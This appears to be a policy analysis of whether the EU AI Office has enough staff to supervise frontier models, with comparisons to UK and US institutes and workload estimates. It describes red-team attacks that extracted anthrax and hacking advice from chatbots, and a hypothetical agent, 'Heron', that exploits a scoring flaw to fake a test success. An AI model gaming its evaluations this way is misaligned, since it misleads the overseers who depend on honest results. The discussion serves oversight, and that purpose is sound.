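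For a long time, the institute could rely on developers' goodwill for access to their models. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it released findings six days later. The EU's cybersecurity agency got access about five months after the announcement.

In September the White House asked developers to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. The Financial Times reported that month that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

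The Commission could respond to a similar refusal with a formal decision and then a fine, at least once the model was on sale in Europe. Its position would be much weaker before release, because the AI Act doesn't require approval for a launch. Britain therefore has better access before release, when a developer can still change the model easily, while the EU has firmer access afterwards.

The Office also has a stronger claim to information about training than the British institute, because the Commission can demand technical documentation from all the companies. The New York Times reported that British researchers don't learn how companies train and build their top models. The institute says it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, however, so it may see parts of the process at some of them.

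### The American centre

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models and develops standards. Its budget is closer to the Office's than to the British institute's. IFP, an American think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and considers it insufficient. The New York Times gives a figure of about $10 million, which may cover a narrower category of spending.

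If an employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, the centre's budget of $10 million to $15 million would pay for 40 to 60 people. The centre probably employs fewer, because this estimate leaves no money for computing or contractors.

Some members of Congress want a much larger centre. During work on a bill in 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise its funding to $100 million, but withdrew it because he couldn't tell exactly what the centre would need. FedScoop reported that the senior Democrat on the committee would have supported the amendment.

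CAISI cannot fine developers, and it may have lost some control over publishing its results. In June 2026 a Republican senator wrote to two White House officials about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). According to NIST, the centre did complete an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model released on 16 June.

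The AI Office also publishes little about its tests. But if the Commission used a test result to fine a company, it would have to explain its reasoning, and a court could examine the evidence. No similar process guarantees that details of CAISI's tests will become public.

| | AI Office, A2 and A3 | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff in 2026 | 71 in July | About 200, over 100 technical | 40 to 60 at most (estimate from budget) |
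| Annual money | €10–16 million (estimate) | £66 million, before the October increase | $10–15 million |
| Can demand a model by law | Yes, since August 2026 | No | No |
| Can fine a developer | Yes, through the Commission | No | No |

### A larger team under the same employer

The Commission has built a bigger enforcement team before, for the Digital Services Act. That team had more than 100 people at the start of 2025, and the Commission planned to expand it to about 200 by the end of that year.

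The platform team works under the same staff law and in the same directorate-general, so the Commission's employment rules don't by themselves keep a team at 71. But the platform team has its own funding from the fees that platforms pay, and it needs many lawyers and policy specialists, who are easier to find than people who can test a model for cyberattack skills. Its growth is good evidence that the Commission can create 200 posts in a field it cares about, but weaker evidence that it could fill them with machine-learning engineers.

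A German draft law proposed the equivalent of 100 full-time staff for the national AI authority, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. That is more than the Commission had in the two units that cover frontier models for all 27 member states. The German authority would supervise AI products, run a test environment for companies and answer their questions, while the Commission would remain responsible for frontier models.

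### What the developers have

The developers have far more computing power than the Office. Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would have access to up to one million of Google's AI chips. That maximum is around 40 times the number in JUPITER, the EU's largest public supercomputer, though the two kinds of chip aren't equivalent.

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the UK's planned AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in model credits, which gives a sense of what that capacity is worth. This is twice the £100 million that the government is investing in the lab and more than ten times the estimated annual cost of A2 and A3. The credits cost the companies less than their face value, since a developer pays for the chips and electricity rather than the customer's price.

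Safety staff are harder to compare because companies define "safety" differently. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in 2024 that about 16 people at OpenAI still worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI, down from about 30. That is fewer than A3 has today, but the figure is more than two years old and excludes people who work on everyday misuse, cybersecurity and policy. Including them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind probably each have several hundred safety staff. This estimate is based on the size of the companies, not on figures they have reported.

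Some private organisations publish clearer numbers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has 30 staff and focuses almost entirely on what models can do as autonomous agents. Gardhouse and colleagues ask how the Office could oversee every kind of risk from agents if one organisation needs 30 people for part of the subject. A3 might have about eight people for each main risk area.

The comparison with METR is useful but a little unfair to the Office. METR invents test methods and publishes research, whereas A3 can adopt existing methods and buy tests from contractors. METR's size is therefore a better guide to the staff needed to advance the field than to the staff needed to review one company's report. However, METR doesn't have to handle incident reports or prepare evidence for a court.

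### Letting AI do the testing

AI can reduce the number of people needed for a test. The British institute's red team, which attacks models to find weaknesses, used an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. The team's job advertisement also lists attacks run by language models among its methods. An engineer at A3 could use similar software to attack Heron overnight and have a model sort the logs by morning.

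Developers can do more of this than anyone else. They have the newest models before release, can run thousands of copies without buying access, and can inspect the models' internals. A3 has to either buy access to a competitor's model to use as an assistant or run an open-weight model itself. If it used OpenAI's model to read confidential logs from Heron, Heron's provider would certainly object. An open-weight model on the Office's own servers avoids this problem, but it may be worse at spotting subtle failures.

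Someone also has to check automatic tests. CAISI has written on its research blog about agents that cheat on evaluations. If Heron found a flaw in the scoring software and used it to record a break-in that never happened, a second model reading only the final score would miss the cheating.

### Does a supervisor have to match the companies it supervises?

Providers have to produce the evidence, and the Act doesn't require the Office to repeat all their work. As Christoph describes the system, the Office evaluates a model itself mainly where that evidence falls short. Under the Code of Practice, providers also have to justify the safety measures they choose. Checking this work can take far less time than doing it.

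Suppose Heron's provider sends A3 the logs of 1,000 break-in attempts and has scored 5% of them wrongly. If an engineer reads 60 logs chosen at random, her chance of finding at least one mistake is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

At half an hour per log, reading 60 logs takes her 30 hours. Reading all 1,000 would take more than 12 weeks. Once she finds an error, the Office can make the provider explain it and check the remaining logs.

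A small enforcement team can also influence companies it never investigates. Christoph argues that platforms took the Digital Services Act more seriously after the Commission opened its first proceedings, although none of those cases produced a fine in the first year. The maximum fine under the AI Act for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. A fine that large could deter Google even if the Office has fewer engineers, provided that Google believes the Office could build a case.

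However, random checks can't show what an experiment nobody ran would have found. Suppose the provider stopped every attempt after 100 steps, and Heron needs 300 to get into the network. All 1,000 logs could be genuine and correctly scored, and the conclusion that Heron can't break in would still be wrong. To catch this mistake, the engineer has to know that attackers would let the model run for longer.

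The British institute warned in July 2026 that tests with a small computing budget can understate a model's cyber risk, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The cost can rise faster than the length of the test. If the software resends the whole record at every step, five times as many steps mean about 25 times as much text for Heron to read. At the prices used earlier, without discounts, the 1,000 attempts would cost almost $1.3 million instead of $52,500.

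The Office could save money by asking the provider to run and pay for the longer test, but it would still need somebody who knows what to ask for. The Act requires evaluations to reflect the "state of the art", which Gardhouse and colleagues say regulators will find hard to enforce without current information about what agents can do. An engineer who last built a cyber test two years ago may read the provider's report carefully and see nothing wrong with a limit of 100 steps.

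The New York Times reported that the British institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and that it needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The developers had far more staff and computing power, so a small team doesn't need to match them to find important problems. But the institute's testers found these gaps by attacking the models, and might well have missed them if they had only read the companies' reports.

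A3 therefore needs enough people in each risk area to design and run serious tests of their own, often enough to stay current. Having a tenth of a developer's safety staff would matter less than having nobody who could challenge the developer's biological tests. On this view, A3's small staff is most worrying in biology, where one resignation could leave the Office dependent on contractors, and least worrying in cybersecurity, where A3 has most of its known strength.

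Too few staff can also make the supervisor slow, even if they are all excellent. The New York Times contrasts AI with drug development, for which governments have dedicated review systems. A drug company normally can't sell a new medicine until the regulator approves it, so a backlog there delays the company, but a backlog at A3 doesn't delay a model's release.

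## How much capacity do outside assessors say the Office needs?

Outside assessors estimate that the Office needs from 160 to more than 200 staff. In July 2026, the two units that enforce the AI Act had 71 people, only about half of them in the AI safety unit (A3).

### Where the numbers come from

The figure of 160 comes from Pour Demain, one of the three organisations behind the November letter on enforcement. According to Christoph's May 2026 summary of its report, Pour Demain found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph doesn't explain in the summary how Pour Demain arrived at that number.

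In September, a Czech technology site reported that eight AI safety think tanks and dozens of experts had asked the Commission for the same number, 160, by the same year (AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026)). The signatories probably took the figure from Pour Demain. If so, the letter shows that many specialists find it reasonable, but it isn't a separate estimate.

It is also unclear whom the 160 would include. AI Founders compares the figure with the 36 people in A3, which would mean more than quadrupling the unit. If the 160 also includes lawyers in the Regulation and Compliance unit (A2), the current team is as large as 71 and would need to slightly more than double. Including the lawyers fits Christoph's wording better, because supervising a model takes lawyers as well as testers.

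AI Founders expects enforcement to depend mainly on complaints for now, and to become systematic once the team reaches even half of the 160. It advises Czech companies that use AI in healthcare or recruitment to prepare. But national authorities supervise most such products, so the size of A3 has little effect on how likely a Czech hospital is to be inspected.

In December 2024, the German MEP Axel Voss called for units A2 and A3 to have over 200 staff by the end of 2025, most of them working on the most advanced models. Seven months after his deadline, the two units had about a third of that number.

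Voss relied mainly on comparisons with the 200 people the Commission had promised for enforcing the Digital Services Act and the more than 150 already at Britain's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called. These figures show what governments are willing to fund, but not how much work the AI Act creates. His better evidence was that the Office was running late. Companies had waited months for a template to describe their training data, and the Commission had begun consulting on the Act's bans only three months before they applied. A staff shortage would explain both delays, but slow approval within the Commission could also have caused them.

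GPAI Oversight, an anonymous website, attributes similar numbers to Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, who helped lead the drafting of the Code of Practice. According to the site, they called for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 for implementation as a whole. The attribution needs better support, because the site also describes the post of safety head as vacant in March 2026, three months after MLex's Bertuzzi reported Delescluse's appointment.

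The New York Times's September 2026 report, based on more than 20 interviews, gave no staffing target, as summarised by Uuk. It found that limited staff and money had held back enforcement, that the Office was still building the technical knowledge it needs, and that fears about European competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation. More engineers would help with the shortage of staff and technical knowledge, but not with the delays caused by competitiveness fears.

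### A workload calculation

A rough calculation can test these figures. Suppose that 10 of the 40 people in A3 manage the unit, do administrative work, supervise contractors or support the Scientific Panel. The other 30 are specialists who each work 220 days a year. They spend half their time on particular models and the rest on developing test methods, handling incidents and briefing colleagues. That gives

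30 × 0.5 × 220 = 3,300 working days a year

The number of models is harder to estimate. Transformer counted 27 companies that had signed the Code by September 2025, but many of them probably have no model with systemic risk. Assume that 12 providers do, and that each sends the Office three model reports a year. A3 then has 36 models to deal with:

3,300 ÷ 36 ≈ 92 days per model

Reading one report carefully might take 30 person-days, if five specialists (one for each of the Code's four named risks and one for security) spend six days each. A test series of 1,000 attempts, like the one for Heron, adds about 63 person-days for reading the logs. The unit could therefore read every report and run roughly one test series per model, if the tasks already existed. If it tested Heron for cyber offence, it would have to rely on the provider's own evidence about biological weapons, loss of control and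 manipulation.

All these inputs are assumptions, and the answer changes a great deal with them:

| Case | Days a year for particular models | Models a year | Days per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious: 24 specialists, a third of their time | 1,760 | 60 | 29 |
| Central: 30 specialists, half their time | 3,300 | 36 | 92 |
| Central, with 10 specialists moved to investigations | 2,200 | 36 | 61 |
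| Favourable: 32 specialists, three quarters of their time | 5,280 | 20 | 264 |

A3 would barely have time to read the reports in the cautious case, but in the favourable case it could read them and test nearly every model for all four risks.

The scenario that includes investigations may soon be the most realistic. If the Commission opened formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and assigned five specialists to each, the time available for each model would fall by a third, to 61 days. That would be enough for the report and only half a test series.

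An average also doesn't show how the work is divided among specialists. If the central case's 3,300 days are split evenly between five subjects, biology gets about 18 days per model. Reading the report takes six of those, leaving 12, about a fifth of what a full test series requires. A cybersecurity engineer with spare time can't do the remaining biology work.

The Office can make the time go further by treating models differently. Suppose it concentrates on five companies with 15 new models a year and only reads the reports on the other 21. Those 21 take 630 days, which leaves

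(3,300 − 630) ÷ 15 = 178 days

for each of the 15, enough for the report and almost two and a half test series. The risk is that the dangerous model comes from a sixth company.

Automation could make an even bigger difference. If software handled four fifths of the log reading, a test series would take about 13 days of a specialist's time instead of 63. Reading the report and testing for all four risks would then take about 80 days, less than the 92 available. A3 could do this with its current staff if it could rely on the software to detect cheating and subtle failures. Doubling the unit without better software would allow only about two test series per model.

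### What 160 people would buy

If all 160 people worked in the safety unit and divided their time as in the central case, each of the 36 models would get about 367 days of staff time. The unit could test every model for all four risks, with people reading every log, and have 85 days per model left to follow up problems.

If the 160 included the same proportion of lawyers as today, the safety unit would have about 81 people. Each model would get 186 days, enough for the report and about two and a half test series. But the target is for 2030, when developers may be releasing more models. With 72 models a year instead of 36, each would get 93 days, the same as now.

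By the same calculation, reading all 36 reports and testing every model for all four risks would take a safety unit of about 123 people without much automation, or 35 if software did most of the log reading. A target of 160 is therefore reasonable if the Office is meant to test most models itself, but looks generous if it mainly checks the developers' work and software can read the logs reliably.

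Cost is unlikely to determine whether staffing grows from 71 to 160 people. The additional 89 would cost between €9 million and €17 million a year at the Commission's own rates, depending on how many were permanent officials. For comparison, the Commission expects its new duties for AI products alone to cost about €8 million a year.

Recruitment would be harder. Reaching 160 by the end of 2030 would require a net gain of about 20 people a year. If two thirds of the team were contract agents, the six-year limit on their employment would eventually force the Office to replace another 18 a year. The Office would need a recruitment round similar to the one planned for 2027 every year, and its first round took more than eight months.

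The 40 or so posts planned for 2027 would close about 45% of the gap between 71 and Pour Demain's 160, and about 31% of the gap to Voss's 200. The true shares may be smaller, because the Commission justified the new posts by its need to supervise AI products rather than frontier models.

 

### The Commission's answer

The Commission's most direct public answer on capacity is Virkkunen's reply to Piotr Müller, a Polish MEP. She pointed to the safety unit's staff of over 40, most with technical backgrounds, Agence Europe reported.

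The reply answers the criticism that Brussels has put only lawyers in charge of AI. It doesn't show that 40 staff are enough, because it doesn't compare that number with the number of models to review or tests to run.

The Commission also has outside experts, which makes its case stronger than critics who count only officials acknowledge. The testing contracts are worth about €3 million a year. If a contractor's specialist costs €200,000 a year, that would pay for 15 people, equal to the full-time equivalent staff A3 has for particular models in the central case. The contractors can build the tasks that the calculation treats as already available. But they don't routinely read the confidential safety reports, and A3 still has to interpret their results.

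Legal powers can save work too. The Commission can make a provider explain a suspicious result, so its engineers don't always have to reproduce it. According to Fortune (2026), the Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations and has launched a tool for whistleblowers. If an employee of Heron's provider reported that the company had stopped every break-in attempt after 100 steps, A3 could learn in an afternoon what it could not learn from 1,000 correctly scored logs. Someone would still have to understand why the limit mattered and sort useful tips from grievances.

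These points weaken the claim that the Office can't do its job with 40 people in A3. They do less to show that A3 could handle several urgent cases at once, because contractors and legal powers help most when A3's own specialists have time to direct the contractors and use the powers.

### Sharing staff with the platform team

Some proposals would change how the EU organises the work. The most modest would connect the AI Office with the team that enforces the Digital Services Act. According to Uuk, Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank Interface recommends that the two link their risk assessments and develop a shared risk matrix.

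ChatGPT is a good test case because both laws apply to it. The platform team looks at risks from the product's design and use, such as harm to minors, while the AI Office looks at the underlying model. Böswald argues that documents prepared under the AI Act can inform the platform assessment but can't replace it.

This kind of cooperation needs no new law or institution, and it could stop two teams from asking OpenAI the same questions. But it would free up few machine-learning engineers, because the platform team doesn't have many to spare. Lawyers would also have to check when officials may use a document collected under one law in a case under the other.

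### Separating supervision from promotion

Lucilla Sioli is responsible both for helping European companies adopt AI and for supervising the models they build on. Withdrawing a popular model would make it harder for her to help companies adopt AI. Both jobs also use money from the same EU programme, so spending more of it on one leaves less for the other.

The Commission could move A2 and A3 into their own directorate. It turned an existing directorate into the AI Office within weeks in 2024, so a reorganisation needn't take years. The United States made a much larger change of this kind in the 1970s. The Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress abolished it and gave regulation to a separate body.

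However, the promotion units know which European businesses depend on a model and how a ban would affect them. A separate directorate would add no testers and would still report to Viola and Virkkunen, who are responsible for both promotion and supervision. The main benefit would be a director whose success depended on supervision alone, and who could argue for the supervision budget without weighing it against the Office's other programmes.

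### A separate agency or institute

A larger change would move the work out of the Commission. In September 2026, experts called for a European digital agency to close the enforcement gap (Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026)). Earlier, while the Office's senior scientific posts were empty, Petropoulos and Reddel had warned that a wider debate about the Office might be necessary if the Commission couldn't fill them with suitable people.

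An agency could offer some contract agents permanent jobs, which the Office can't. It would also be more separate from commissioners negotiating with Washington over trade. If it covered platforms as well as AI, it could move specialists between cases.

An AI agency would take a long time to set up. The Commission proposed AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, in 2021, and AMLA is due to begin supervising financial companies directly in 2028. If the Commission proposed an AI agency after its 2029 report and setting it up took as long, the agency would start supervising developers around 2036. AMLA also uses the EU pay scale, so becoming an agency wouldn't close the pay gap with developers. Officials who expected their unit to move might leave before it did.

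A testing institute without the power to fine would be easier to create, because it wouldn't raise the same legal questions about transferring the Commission's powers. Developers might also be more willing to show unreleased models to it than to an enforcer. The "EU evaluation capacity" planned for 2027 could develop into such an institute.

If such an institute finds a serious problem and passes the result to A3, developers will treat the institute as part of the enforcer. If it keeps the result confidential, A3 may have to repeat the test. The institute would also compete with A3 for the same few specialists. An institute that develops methods and trains testers for both bodies would avoid most of these problems.

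### Inspectors inside the companies

Hungary's proposal to put EU safety teams inside the developers would address a weakness that extra staff in Brussels can't fully remove. Someone who reads a company's reports sees the tests it chose to run, but an inspector working alongside its engineers might also hear about a cancelled test or see that a monitor had been switched off.

One precedent is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations resident inspectors at power plants and limits how long they can stay at one site so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

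Placing inspectors permanently at AI companies faces considerable legal obstacles. The AI Act lets the Commission demand information and access for an evaluation, but it doesn't provide for a permanent presence at a company. It also exempts most research and testing before release, the work an inspector could most usefully observe. The leading developers are mostly American, and the US government might object to EU officials working in their offices. A voluntary arrangement would avoid some of these difficulties, but a company could end it once the inspectors became inconvenient.

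Staffing is also a constraint, since two inspectors at each of five companies would take 10 of the 30 specialists in the central case. If the other 20 divided their time as before, A3 would have about 61 days for each model, the same as if it were conducting two large investigations. In a safety unit of 160 with 120 specialists, assigning 10 inspectors would reduce the time per model by only about 8%.

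### Checking what the developers declare

The November letter to EU leaders also asked, more narrowly, for the capacity to verify what providers declare. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories also want the EU to support the international Technology Stability Board for AI that Canada has proposed.

Verification suits a small team because the team can check a sample of claims. If A3 spent 10 days checking selected claims in each of the 36 model reports, it would use 360 days a year, about 11% of the time available in the central case. The checks would be better at catching false or careless statements than at catching badly designed tests, so A3 would still need to run some experiments of its own.

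An international board could spread the cost of monitoring across more countries. According to Uuk, Virkkunen has acknowledged that the US government opposes international regulation. Without American cooperation, a board would have trouble getting information from most of the leading developers. The Commission can already demand that information for models on the European market.
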